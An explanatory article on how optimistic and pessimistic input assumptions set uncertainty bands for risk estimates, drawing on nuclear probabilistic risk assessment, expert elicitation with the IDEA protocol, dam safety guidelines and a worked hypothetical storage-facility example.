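# Uncertainty bands for risk estimates: how optimistic and pessimistic assumptions set the range

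## How a risk estimate is assembled from separate judgments

An uncertainty band for a risk estimate is the range between the results of an optimistic and a pessimistic run of the same calculation. The calculation combines several inputs, such as how often something goes wrong and how likely each safeguard is to fail, into one probability or expected loss, called an aggregate risk estimate. Some inputs come from records, but others come from judgment, and a second careful person could judge them differently and get a different answer. The band shows how much the answer could vary across the input values people are prepared to consider. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s, and researchers have more recently applied the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Pension administrators, climate scientists and central banks publish similar-looking ranges, though these do not always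 mean the same thing.

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed defining risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) report in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used this definition ever since. Uncertainty bands mostly concern the likelihood.

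### Why analysts split a rare event into parts

The obvious way to estimate how often nuclear reactors have accidents is to divide the number of past accidents by the number of reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). Several people did this after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and Siu and colleagues collected the results. Cochran counted eleven accidents in 14,400 reactor-years, or about 8 per 10,000. Kaiser counted three, treating the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as one event, and got about 2 per 10,000. The two estimates differ mostly because Cochran and Kaiser made different judgments about what counts as an accident.

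Counting also means treating all reactors as interchangeable, across designs and decades. Siu and colleagues reject that assumption. Detailed estimates for 61 American reactors range from about 4 per million to 1 per 10,000 a year, and operators have changed their plants a good deal since the early accidents. For events that have never happened, counting gives almost no information. American reactors had no large early release of radioactivity in about 3,840 reactor-years. When Siu and colleagues turned that record into a probability distribution, the 5th percentile (the true rate has a 5% chance of being lower) was 2 per billion and the 95th (a 5% chance of being higher) was 1 per 10,000, a difference of a factor of 50,000. They warn that the lower figure in particular depends on the mathematical starting assumptions.

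The individual failures that lead to an accident, such as a broken pump, a diesel generator that won't start, or a downed power line, are more common than the accident itself and happen often enough to leave records. Pumps are also similar enough that the record of one is a fair guide to another, which isn't true of whole power stations. Analysts therefore estimate the probability of each failure and multiply the probabilities together. Estimating the failures separately also shows which ones contribute most to the risk. In 1975, WASH-1400, the first comprehensive reactor study, found that small pipe breaks could matter more than the large break that engineers had designed plants to survive.

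Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They calculate risk as the frequency of triggering events, times the probability that the whole sequence follows, times the size of the harm. For deliberate misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI could affect the two separately. They generally keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step numerically.

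They also think splitting can go too far. Someone who judges whether a hacking group will get into a network draws on a general sense of how often such groups succeed by any route. When asked about five named sub-steps, the same person leaves out routes that those steps don't cover. Experts may also picture different routes for different steps, so multiplying their estimates describes an attack that nobody had in mind. Missing routes affect uncertainty bands too, because a route left out of the model adds nothing to the pessimistic run either. WASH-1400, for example, gave fire only cursory treatment, and detailed fire models came after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975.

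### The calculation, with an invented example

The steps combine by the product rule of probability. For two failures A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

A further failure C would contribute another factor, P(C given A and B), and so on. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

A hypothetical facility stores hazardous material and has two safeguards. Occasionally a triggering event occurs, such as a fire. If the first safeguard fails, the second can still contain the material, but if both fail, the material escapes. For each input to the risk estimate, an analyst records a best guess and the lowest and highest values worth considering.

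| Input | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering events per year, f | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chance that the first safeguard fails, p1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Chance that the second fails once the first has failed, p2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The central run uses the best guesses throughout:

h = f × p1 × p2 = 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.003

Here h is the hazard rate, the expected number of releases per year.

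The estimate needs the probability that the second safeguard fails once the first has failed. Suppose that routine tests on ordinary days show the second safeguard failing one time in twenty. Entering 0.05 on that basis would be a mistake, because a fire big enough to defeat the first safeguard may well have damaged the second, or the same badly trained crew may run both. Using 0.05 instead of 0.15 gives a hazard rate of 0.001, a third of the central value. Reactor analysts call failures with a shared cause common-cause failures, and Siu and colleagues list them among the dangers that WASH-1400 brought to light.

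A second formula turns the yearly rate into the chance of at least one release within T years:

R(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

This follows from dividing the T years into n short slices. The chance of a release in any one slice is about hT/n, so the chance of no release in any of them is (1 − hT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−hT) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one release is therefore 1 − exp(−hT). With h = 0.003, this is 0.3% over one year, 3.0% over ten, 8.6% over thirty and 26% over a hundred. Multiplying h by T works nearly as well while the result is small (9% over thirty years), but with a hazard rate of 0.05 it gives 150% over thirty years, while the formula gives 78%.

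Siu and colleagues list the assumptions behind the formula. Triggering events occur at a constant rate, an event in one period does not change the chance of an event in another, and two events never happen at the same instant. The safeguards' chances of failing also stay the same from one trigger to the next. The constant rate is doubtful over thirty years because equipment ages and managers fix things, and Siu and colleagues concede that it does not hold for reactors over long periods. A rate of 0.003 per year means an average of one release every 333 years, but the releases would not be evenly spaced. Under these assumptions, the chance of at least one release in the first 333 years is 63%, and a century without a release does not make one more likely in the following year.

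The remaining judgment is the size of the harm. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* defines expected loss as probability times damage, in units such as euros per year. If a release cost €10 million, the central run would give an expected loss of €30,000 a year. This figure is useful for weighing the price of a new safeguard, but it doesn't distinguish a rare €10 million release from a minor leak that costs €30,000 every year. The storage example therefore stops at the probability of a release.

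### Judgment, chance and ignorance

An input is subjective when it rests on judgment rather than on a measured frequency. The trigger frequency f could come from logs, given enough similar facilities. The value of p2 is much harder to measure. At the central values, the first safeguard fails 0.02 times a year, so at a single facility the second is needed about once in fifty years. Analysts therefore have to rely on judgment for p2, and they usually ask experts for a best guess and a plausible range.

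Measurement can itself require judgment. Counting reactor accidents, for example, meant deciding whether Fukushima was one accident or three. Judgment can also overstate risk. Early reactor studies relied on expert judgment for the frequency of triggering events, and Siu and colleagues note that the frequencies later calculated from statistics were lower.

Even someone who knew that the best guesses for f, p1 and p2 were exactly right would not know whether the facility will have a release in the next thirty years, only that the chance is 8.6%. Risk analysts call this kind of uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, aleatory uncertainty. Doubt about whether p2 is 0.15 or 0.45 is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right number and shrinks with more evidence. Siu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pump. The number of times it will fail in a series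 of trials is a matter of chance, while its underlying failure rate is a fixed number that nobody knows precisely. Ten times as much data, with the same proportion of failures, narrows the range for the rate considerably but leaves the next trial about as unpredictable as before.

The border between chance and ignorance is partly a modelling decision. An engineer who could inspect every valve might explain a failure that everyone else puts down to luck. *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* treats risk as dependent on what a person does, knows and does not know. A band around R(T) represents ignorance, since each curve already accounts for chance.

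Monte Carlo simulation is a common way to work out how uncertainty about the inputs affects the estimate. The analyst first gives each input a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer then draws random values of f, p1 and p2, calculates h and R(30), and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution, which gives the analyst the median, the average or the range that holds the middle 80%. Murray and colleagues run their models this way, and they stress that the randomness represents only uncertainty about the parameters. Once the parameters are drawn, the calculation is fixed, and it doesn't simulate whether a particular attack succeeds. The average of the draws can differ from the result of the central run. Siu and colleagues give the example of a reactor whose accident rate follows a lopsided (lognormal) distribution, with a median of 10 per million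 a year and an average of 27 per million, because the high values pull the average up.

### Three pictures that look alike

A shaded region on a risk chart may show the range between an optimistic and a pessimistic set of assumptions. The analyst calculates the risk once with the values that together give the lowest risk considered and once with those that give the highest, then shades the space between the two curves. This method uses no probability distributions, so it doesn't assign a probability to the region or give any reason to think the middle is more likely than the edges.

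A probability band can look identical to a range set by optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. Siu and colleagues draw three curves of the R(T) kind, for the 5th percentile, the mean and the 95th percentile of an event rate. The outer two curves enclose 90% of the probability because the analyst started from a distribution for the rate. That figure is only as good as the distribution and the model behind it. Published ranges for reactors typically span a factor of ten or more. According to Siu and colleagues, these ranges usually cover only doubt about the parameter values, leaving out doubt about the model structure (the choice of steps, links and formulas) and any scenario outside the scope of the study, such as a security threat.

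The range may also run from the lowest to the highest answer that different experts or models gave. The accident counts made after Fukushima range from 1 per 10,000 to 2 per 1,000 reactor-years, partly because they measure different things; the highest figure covers only certain boiling water reactors. The estimates for 61 American reactors differ partly because the plants differ, and Siu and colleagues caution against treating that spread as the percentiles for any one plant. A spread can also be narrow when every expert is very unsure. Five experts who all answer 9% produce no spread, even if each would accept anything from 1% to 50%.

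A probability band can reflect disagreement among experts, but someone has to decide how to combine their judgments. For each draw of the simulation, Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random, with equal probability, and take all the inputs from that expert's distributions. The result is a proper probability distribution, but it would change if they gave some experts more weight.

The vertical axis of a chart of R(T) shows a probability, whichever procedure produced the region. A band from 1% to 70% at year thirty means that the chance of a release by then is 1% on the optimistic assumptions and 70% on the pessimistic ones. It does not mean that between 1% and 70% of the stored material will escape, or that outcomes will range from mild to severe. On a chart of future inflation, the axis shows a quantity that can later be measured, so a statistician can check whether the actual figure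 fell inside the band. The storage facility will either have had a release by year thirty or not, so there will never be an observed value such as 20% to compare with the band. A release would count against the optimistic assumptions without refuting them, since they allowed a chance of one in a hundred.

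## Choosing the input values and computing the band

To draw a band for the storage facility, an analyst must first define what counts as a release and the date by which it must happen. A spill on the floor and a cloud over the nearest village have different probabilities, so people with different events in mind will give different numbers without disagreeing. Suppose the event is that at least one kilogram leaves the building in the next thirty years. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends stating the time, place, units and method of measurement in each question. Even then, a question can be ambiguous. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the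 data had reviewed the questions beforehand, but two questions still turned out to be ambiguous and drew widely scattered answers.

The analyst then lists the inputs and works out whether increasing each one raises or lowers the risk. For the storage facility, the hazard rate rises with more triggering events or a higher chance that either safeguard fails. If the analyst had instead recorded the chance that the first safeguard works, its high value would belong in the optimistic set. Lists often mix the two kinds of input, so the optimistic set isn't always the set of low numbers. The analyst can check this by moving one input at a time from low to high and seeing whether the result rises or falls. The direction can depend on the values of the other inputs in more complicated models, though not in a plain product of positive numbers.

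### What "low" and "high" mean

A low value could be an expert's 10th percentile, the view of a named group such as the site's engineers or its inspectors, or a plausible extreme, meaning that nobody consulted would seriously argue for a lower value. The storage table uses plausible extremes.

The analyst has to define "optimistic" and "pessimistic" the same way for every input. If the trigger frequency ran from its 10th to its 90th percentile while p2 ran between plausible extremes, p2 would look more uncertain partly because its range was defined more broadly.

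When input values come from different camps, each camp's values belong together as a set. Suppose the engineers think that fires are common but easy to contain, and put f at 0.25, p1 at 0.10 and p2 at 0.05. The inspectors think that fires are rare but the safeguards are poor, and put the same inputs at 0.04, 0.40 and 0.45. The engineers' hazard rate is 0.00125 and the inspectors' is 0.0072, which give risks of 3.7% and 19% over thirty years. Taking the worst value of each input from either camp gives 74%, which neither camp believes. A band between the camps' estimates is the right choice for showing how far they disagree, but not for showing how bad things could be if each camp is right about the inputs it worries about.

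The range should also reflect uncertainty about the input's long-run value, not its variation from one occasion to the next. For example, a safeguard that fails 15% of the time will fail completely on some days, but those days don't justify entering 100% as its high value.

### Asking the experts

The analyst can take input values from records where they exist. The other values have to come from asking people, whose answers depend a good deal on how they are asked. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a set procedure for asking them. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions.

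Experts first investigate the question on their own and submit private answers. They may use any source and talk to anyone except each other. A facilitator then circulates a graph of all the answers under code names, and the group discusses why they differ. The experts don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and show whether everyone read the question the same way. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically.

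For each quantity, the experts answer four questions in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

According to Hemming and colleagues, the words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage useless answers such as 0 and 1 for a probability. People give the lowest and highest values first so that they think about the evidence for each before settling on a best guess. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean that they think the truth is more likely to lie outside their range than inside it, which people rarely believe.

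When the quantity is itself the probability of a single event, the protocol omits the fourth question, since few people can say how confident they are in a degree of confidence. An analyst can often avoid the problem by asking about frequencies. For p2, the analyst can ask, "Out of 100 occasions on which the first safeguard failed, on how many would the second fail too?" For rates, it helps to ask about the gap between events. Shevchenko and Peters (2013), in *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, report that risk specialists at banks cope well with questions about how often a loss above a given size occurs, and answer in the form "once every so many years". The storage table's trigger frequencies correspond to one event every 25, 10 and 4 years. The longest gap gives the lowest rate, which is easy to get backwards.

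### Putting the ranges on one scale

One expert's range may carry 60% confidence and another's 90%, so the analyst rescales them all to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. With L, B and U for the lowest value, best guess and highest value, C for the stated confidence and S for the common level, the formulas are:

new low = B − (B − L) × S/C

new high = B + (U − B) × S/C

An expert might say that the second safeguard would fail on 9 to 30 occasions out of 100, with a best guess of 15 and 60% confidence in that range. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. This lowers the low value from 9 to 7 and raises the high value from 30 to 35.

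The formula is crude because it assumes that confidence grows in proportion to width, and it can give impossible values. An expert with the same best guess, a lowest value of 2 and only 50% confidence would get a new low of −5.8. Hemming and colleagues cut such values off at the limit, here zero. That does little harm on a graph meant to start a discussion. But when the value is multiplied by others to get a hazard rate, a zero makes the whole rate zero, and the optimistic curve would never show any risk. The protocol's remedy is to show experts their rescaled ranges and ask them to correct any that don't match what they believe. An analyst could also stretch the ratio between the best guess and the lowest value instead of the difference, which gives this expert a new low of about 0.6 in 100.

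An expert's 80% range doesn't have to run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The expert has given a 20% chance that the truth falls outside the range, but hasn't said how that chance divides between the two sides. The protocol also doesn't define the best guess, which could be a mean, a median or the single most likely value. An analyst who needs a specific one has to ask for it.

### Combining several people's answers

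Most users of the protocol average the experts' lows, best guesses and highs separately. Hemming and colleagues favour this method because it is quick and participants understand it, but they acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Two later comparisons, drawing on a collection of 73 elicitation studies, found that it performed worse than fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and then combining the distributions.

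The average also depends on the units. If one expert expects a fire every 4 years and another every 25, the average gap is 14.5 years, or 0.07 fires a year. Averaging the two rates gives 0.145, about twice as many. And if a band is meant to cover the plausible extremes, averaging removes them. If three experts put the highest value of p2 at 0.20, 0.45 and 0.70, the average is 0.45, and the band leaves out the most worried expert's value. The analyst can use the most extreme answer instead, provided someone has checked that it isn't a mistake.

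Experts do sometimes make mistakes. Hemming and colleagues give an example from the reef work, in which a group estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would count per two-minute tow. All but one of them answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the survey's count of 0.14. Without the discussion, an analyst would have had to either use the inflated average or exclude an expert for disagreeing.

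Choosing better-qualified experts seems to help less than one might expect. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise correlated usefully with accuracy. Groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people who completed both rounds. The main resource required is the experts' time. Murray and colleagues, who use IDEA for AI risk, needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert for one risk model. They kept the same group throughout because estimating one input often helps with the next. They have also tried using language models as substitute experts. On one risk model, the language models gave less weight than the humans did to top scores on a hacking benchmark, because the benchmark consists only of competition puzzles.

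### Ranges are usually too narrow

In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested the four questions on epidemiologists, public health experts and ecologists in three small studies. After the ranges were rescaled to 80% confidence, they contained the truth 68% of the time. The usual alternative, asking for an 80% range from the start, seems to do worse, though with so few participants the size of the difference is very uncertain. This apparent advantage is the main reason to ask people how confident they are in their range, even though the analyst will then rescale it.

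In Hemming and colleagues' reef study, the typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, after discussion. Only 13 of the 14 questions could be scored, so the gain amounts to one more question where the range contained the truth. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, so the gain can't be confidently attributed to discussion.

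*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in which 550 members of the public estimated percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Their 80% ranges contained the true value between 62% and 67% of the time. Half gave their best guess first and half gave it last, and the order made no significant difference to how wide the ranges were or how often they contained the true value. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last. The case for asking about the extremes first is therefore weaker than the protocol's users tend to assume, although doing so adds no work if the analyst needs all the numbers anyway.

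Higher confidence levels seem to be harder to meet. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide. In *Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (2024), a study of people analysing data with a privacy-protection tool, 14 participants aimed for ranges that would contain the truth 95% of the time, and nearly 70% of their ranges did. The ranges that contained the truth averaged about 29 units across, and those that missed averaged 13. It may therefore be better to ask for a modest confidence level and widen the ranges afterwards with a formula, but then much of the final width comes from the formula.

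*Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) proposes a statistical model to correct for overconfidence. A rougher method is to assume that errors follow a bell curve. A range that contains the truth 65% of the time then has to be about 1.37 times as wide to contain it 80% of the time, so the expert's range of 7 to 35 failures out of 100 becomes roughly 4 to 42. However, these hit rates come from questions whose answers became known soon afterwards, and nobody knows whether people are more or less overconfident about a safeguard that is needed once in fifty years.

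The error is larger in the band than in any single input because it compounds across the inputs. If each of the three high values in the storage example should be 20% higher, the pessimistic hazard rate should be 73% higher.

### Could each set describe one facility?

Before running the calculation, the analyst should check whether all the values in a set could be true together. The pessimistic values easily could, because old wiring and a badly trained crew would make fires frequent and both safeguards unreliable.

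The optimistic set is less obvious, because a first safeguard that fails only one time in ten may fail only in the worst fires, which are also the most likely to disable the second safeguard. In that case p2 should be closer to 0.45 than to 0.05, and using 0.45 gives a hazard rate of 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.0018, nine times the rate from the three low values. The low value of p2 makes sense only if the first safeguard's rare failures have a cause unrelated to the fire's severity, such as a jammed valve. The storage example assumes they do. In a real case, the analyst would ask the experts about p2 again after telling them how reliable to assume the first safeguard is.

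Murray and colleagues would expect easier attacks to attract more attackers, but their models don't link the number of attackers to the chance that an attack succeeds. An optimistic set of inputs with very few attackers is hard to justify if it also assumes that attacks are likely to succeed.

If a set fails this test, the analyst replaces the offending value with the most extreme one that fits and notes the change. A set that passes can still be very unlikely, because it puts every input at its extreme at once.

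### Running the sets

The optimistic hazard rate is 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0002 a year, or an average of one release every 5,000 years. The pessimistic rate is 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.045, or one every 22 years. Putting these and the central rate of 0.003 into R(T) = 1 − exp(−hT) gives the chance of at least one release:

| Within | Optimistic set | Central run | Pessimistic set |
|---|---|---|---|
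| 1 year | 0.02% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| 10 years | 0.2% | 3.0% | 36% |
| 30 years | 0.6% | 8.6% | 74% |
| 100 years | 2.0% | 26% | 99% |

The band is the region between the optimistic and pessimistic columns. Raising any of the three inputs raises the hazard rate, which raises R(T) at every date. Setting all three to their low values therefore gives the lowest result, and setting all three to their high values gives the highest. The analyst doesn't need to compute the other six combinations of low and high values.

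The last step is to record the exact questions, each expert's answers in both rounds, the confidence levels before and after rescaling, the reasons people gave, and any combination the analyst rejected as impossible. Hemming and colleagues complain that few published elicitations give enough detail for anyone to check them. Recording the reasons also lets other people dispute them. As a test, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with written reasons, having falsified three of them, and he objected to all three. The test involved only one expert, but he could hardly have identified those three from a chart with a shaded region.

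### Curves that cross

Two runs are enough only when each input changes the risk in the same direction at every date. Suppose the analyst doesn't know whether the operator will refurbish the facility. Building work would raise the hazard rate from 0.003 to 0.009 for five years, after which new equipment would cut it to 0.001. Because the rate changes over time, the hT in the formula becomes the sum of the yearly rates up to year T.

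| Within | No refurbishment | Refurbishment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| 20 years | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 30 years | 8.6% | 6.8% |

Refurbishment is the pessimistic assumption at year five and the optimistic one at year thirty. An analyst who needs a band for a single date can choose the optimistic and pessimistic inputs for that date. For a band over the whole period, the analyst has to run the estimate with and without refurbishment and take the lower and the higher result at each date. The two curves meet at year twenty because the extra risk from the building work and the later benefit balance by then. This input therefore adds no width to the band at that date, even though the analyst is still just as uncertain about the operator's plans.

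An edge assembled in this way doesn't describe any facility. The lower edge follows the curve without refurbishment for twenty years and then switches to the curve with it, which would require getting the new equipment without the building work. Each point on the edge still correctly gives the lowest chance of a release by that date, but the difference between two points doesn't give the increase in risk between those dates. Between years five and thirty, the lower edge rises by 5.3 percentage points, while the chance of a release rises by 7.1 points without refurbishment and by 2.4 points with it. Subtraction works in the original storage example because each edge there follows one scenario from start to finish. When the edges combine different scenarios, it helps to draw a few complete scenarios as lines inside the band.

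### When the worst value is in the middle

Sometimes a value inside an input's range, rather than at either end, gives the extreme result. Suppose the stored material gives off a vapour that ignites only when it makes up a moderate share of the air, because too little vapour doesn't provide enough fuel and too much doesn't leave enough oxygen. The analyst thinks the share could be anything from 2% to 20%. Triggering events occur at a rate of 0.04 a year at either end of that range and 0.25 a year at a share of 10%. With both safeguards at their best-guess values, the chance of a release within thirty years is 3.5% at either end and 20% at a share of 10%.

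An analyst who ran only the two ends of the range would get a band with no width and conclude that the vapour didn't matter. The mistake would be obvious if the best guess were 10%, because the central run would come out far above both edges, but nothing would look wrong if the best guess were 3%.

The analyst can find such cases by trying values between the extremes. Inputs known to move the risk in only one direction can stay at their extremes, so here the analyst fixes the two safeguards and runs the vapour at every whole percentage from 2 to 20, which takes 19 runs. Three inputs without a known direction, each tried at 19 values, would need 6,859 runs, and five would need about 2.5 million, so larger models call for an optimisation program that moves step by step towards higher risk. Such a program can stop at a minor peak, so it is safer to start it from several places. Drawing random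 combinations is easier but tends to miss the extremes. If each of three inputs is equally likely to land anywhere in its range, only one draw in a thousand puts all three in their top tenth, and with ten inputs it is one in ten billion.

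## What the height and the width of a band each show

The height of a band, meaning its position on the risk axis, shows how large the risk is under the assumptions the analyst allows. Its width, the distance between its edges, shows how much the estimate depends on which of those assumptions are chosen. At year thirty, the storage facility's band runs from 0.6% to 74%, with the central run at 8.6%. Suppose an engineer then inspects the second safeguard and finds that, once the first has failed, it fails at least 30 times in 100. The low value of p2 rises from 0.05 to 0.30, and the best guess from 0.15 to, say, 0.35. The band now runs from 3.5% to 74%, with the central run at 19%. It is narrower because the owner knows more about the second safeguard, and higher because that safeguard is less reliable than the best guess had assumed.

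### Four combinations

The owners of four other hypothetical facilities would accept up to a 5% chance of release over thirty years. A wide band has no single height, so "high" and "low" here refer to the central run's estimate.

| Facility | Optimistic set | Central run | Pessimistic set | What the band supports doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: high, narrow | 40% | 45% | 50% | Reduce the risk |
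| B: high, wide | 2% | 45% | 90% | Take temporary precautions and investigate |
| C: low, narrow | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | Keep up routine monitoring |
| D: low, wide | 0.01% | 0.6% | 30% | Investigate before relying on the low estimate |

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns dams across the western United States, makes decisions in much the same way. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) recommend reducing the risk when both the estimate and confidence in it are high, and learning more first when confidence is low.

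At facility A, every admitted assumption gives a risk far above 5%, so further study would mostly delay the repairs. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Building the Case* (2019) includes a similar example. Engineers had drilled about every fifty feet along a dam and repeatedly found loose material that an earthquake could liquefy, and an active fault lay 12 kilometres away. They estimated the chance of failure at 0.0035 a year. The expected number of deaths was 0.18 or 0.63 a year, depending on how fast the dam would give way. Both far exceed the guideline value of 0.001, so the case for repairs was the same either way.

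Facility B has the same central run as A, but expensive repairs there might turn out to be unnecessary, so it makes sense to investigate first. The facility keeps running in the meantime, however. At the original storage facility, the chance of a release during a two-year study would be 0.04% on the optimistic assumptions and 8.6% on the pessimistic ones. Cheap precautions, such as storing less material until the study ends, are therefore worth considering.

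It is less clear how urgently an owner should treat such a case. The 2011 edition of the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* gave dams suspected of very high risk the second-highest of five priority ratings, even if confidence was low. The Bureau now lists high confidence as a typical feature of the top two ratings, and relatively high risk with low confidence under the fourth. These are guides rather than fixed rules, but giving confidence so much weight could leave a dam with a possibly very high risk waiting behind one with a smaller, better-understood risk.

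Facility C needs little beyond inspections and perhaps some cheap improvements. Facility D has the same central run, but its low estimate depends on inputs that could be wrong. Another Bureau of Reclamation example is an old dam whose builders dumped the outer slopes from railway trestles and washed fine soil into the space between them. Over the years, crews laid asphalt several times to level dips beside the spillway. The dips might have formed because water was carrying soil away, or the ground might simply have settled. The dam had gone more than eighty years without a significant seepage incident, so the engineers did not recommend repairs, but they thought an investigation could change their recommendation.

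### Width depends on the scale

Facility C's band is 0.3 percentage points wide. A band with an upper edge of 0.8% can't be more than 0.8 points wide, however much the experts disagree. Whether a low band counts as wide therefore depends on how the analyst measures width.

At thirty years, the storage facility's band is 73.5 percentage points wide. The pessimistic probability is about 124 times the optimistic one, and the pessimistic hazard rate is 225 times the optimistic one. If triggering events were a hundred times rarer under every assumption, the band would run from 0.006% to 1.3% and look like a slightly thick line on a chart from 0% to 100%. But the analyst would be just as unsure about the inputs, and the pessimistic hazard rate would still be 225 times the optimistic one.

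The ratio better measures how far the disputed inputs move the estimate, while the difference in percentage points is more useful for working out what is at stake. If a release would cost €10 million and close the facility for good, each percentage point of probability adds €100,000 to the expected loss. The disputed inputs then change the expected loss by about €7.3 million at the original facility and €130,000 at the safer one. Ratios can also make a trivial gain look impressive. The Bureau of Reclamation gives the example of rebuilding an entire spillway to cut the annual chance of failure from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million. This would halve the risk, but the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

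A chart's axis should match the comparison the reader needs to make. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences in percentage points. A linear axis is suitable for decisions about expected loss and for bands that stay well away from 0% and 100%.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios. This suits small probabilities, especially when the model multiplies its inputs, because doubling an input moves a small risk by about the same distance wherever it starts. Reclamation's guideline values for the chance of a dam failing run from 1 in 10,000 a year down to 1 in a million, and a linear axis reaching 1% would place them all in its bottom hundredth. A logarithmic axis works badly for high probabilities. Probabilities of 50% and 99% appear close together because they differ by only a factor of two, even though the chance of avoiding a release is fifty times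 greater at 50% than at 99%.

A log-odds axis spreads out probabilities near 0% and near 100%. It shows the logarithm of the odds, which are p/(1 − p) for an event with probability p. The step from 1% to 2% is therefore as long as the step from 98% to 99%. This suits a band that starts near 0% and ends near 100%, as the storage facility's does over a century.

*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, a 2025 paper on predicting individual patients' risks, calculates ranges in log-odds and converts them back to probabilities. Ranges of equal width in log-odds can have very different widths in probability. A range of one unit (in natural logarithms) on either side of 50% becomes 27% to 73%, which is 46 percentage points wide. The same range around 1% becomes 0.4% to 2.7%, which is 2.3 points wide. Few people think in log-odds, so it helps to label a log-odds axis with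 percentages. Neither a logarithmic nor a log-odds axis can show a probability of exactly zero.

### Width changes with the horizon

The width also depends on how many years the estimate covers. The table compares the storage facility's pessimistic and optimistic results over different periods, with the same inputs for every period.

| Within | Difference in percentage points | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds | Ratio of hazard rates |
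|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.4 | 220 | 230 | 225 |
| 10 years | 36.0 | 181 | 284 | 225 |
| 30 years | 73.5 | 124 | 475 | 225 |
| 100 years | 96.9 | 50 | 4,400 | 225 |
| 1,000 years | 81.9 | 5.5 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 225 |

In percentage points, the band widens at first because the pessimistic curve rises much faster than the optimistic one. Once the pessimistic curve gets close to 100%, it can hardly rise any further, while the optimistic curve keeps rising and closes the gap. If hL is the optimistic hazard rate and hH the pessimistic one, the width after T years is:

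W(T) = exp(−hL × T) − exp(−hH × T)

The width is greatest when both curves are rising at the same speed:

T = ln(hH/hL) / (hH − hL)

The band for the storage facility is widest after about 121 years, when it spans 97 points. It then narrows, even though nobody has learned anything about the safeguards.

With higher hazard rates, the band starts to narrow much sooner. If the rate lies between 0.05 and 0.2 a year, the band runs from 39% to 86% at year ten and from 78% to almost 100% at year thirty, so its width falls from 47 percentage points to 22. Both ranges come from the same two hazard rates, so the narrower band at year thirty doesn't mean that the analyst understands the thirty-year risk better than the ten-year risk.

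As the horizon lengthens, the storage facility's band shrinks steadily on a logarithmic axis but grows steadily on a log-odds axis. Only the ratio of the hazard rates stays the same, because these are already expressed per year. FERC (2020), the US energy regulator, similarly says in its dam safety guidelines that a risk stated as a likelihood per year is an intensity, which doesn't depend on how long the risk lasts. Analysts comparing estimates for different periods should therefore compare hazard rates if these are roughly constant. If the rates change over time, as they would with a refurbishment, they need to recalculate both estimates for the same period.

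### Reading a band against a threshold

Suppose the storage facility's owner must agree an evacuation plan with the nearest village if the thirty-year risk exceeds 0.5%, and must install a third safeguard if it exceeds 5%. The whole band, from 0.6% to 74%, lies above 0.5%, so the owner needs the evacuation plan whichever of the admitted assumptions are correct. But 5% falls inside the band, so whether the facility needs a third safeguard depends on how the dispute about the inputs is settled.

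The evacuation decision is less secure than it looks, because the lower edge of the band is only just above the threshold. If each of the three low values were 6% lower, the optimistic risk would fall just below 0.5%. Experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, so an error of that size is quite possible. The Bureau of Reclamation treats risks just above and just below a guideline as essentially the same, since the estimates are too imprecise to tell them apart. *Analytical Replication Improves Precision but Does Not Create Environmental Replication*, a 2026 study of contaminated soil, also found that for some soils with lead levels close to a threshold, the choice of physical sample changed the classification in about half of the simulations. None of the soils crossed the broader boundaries for overall health risk.

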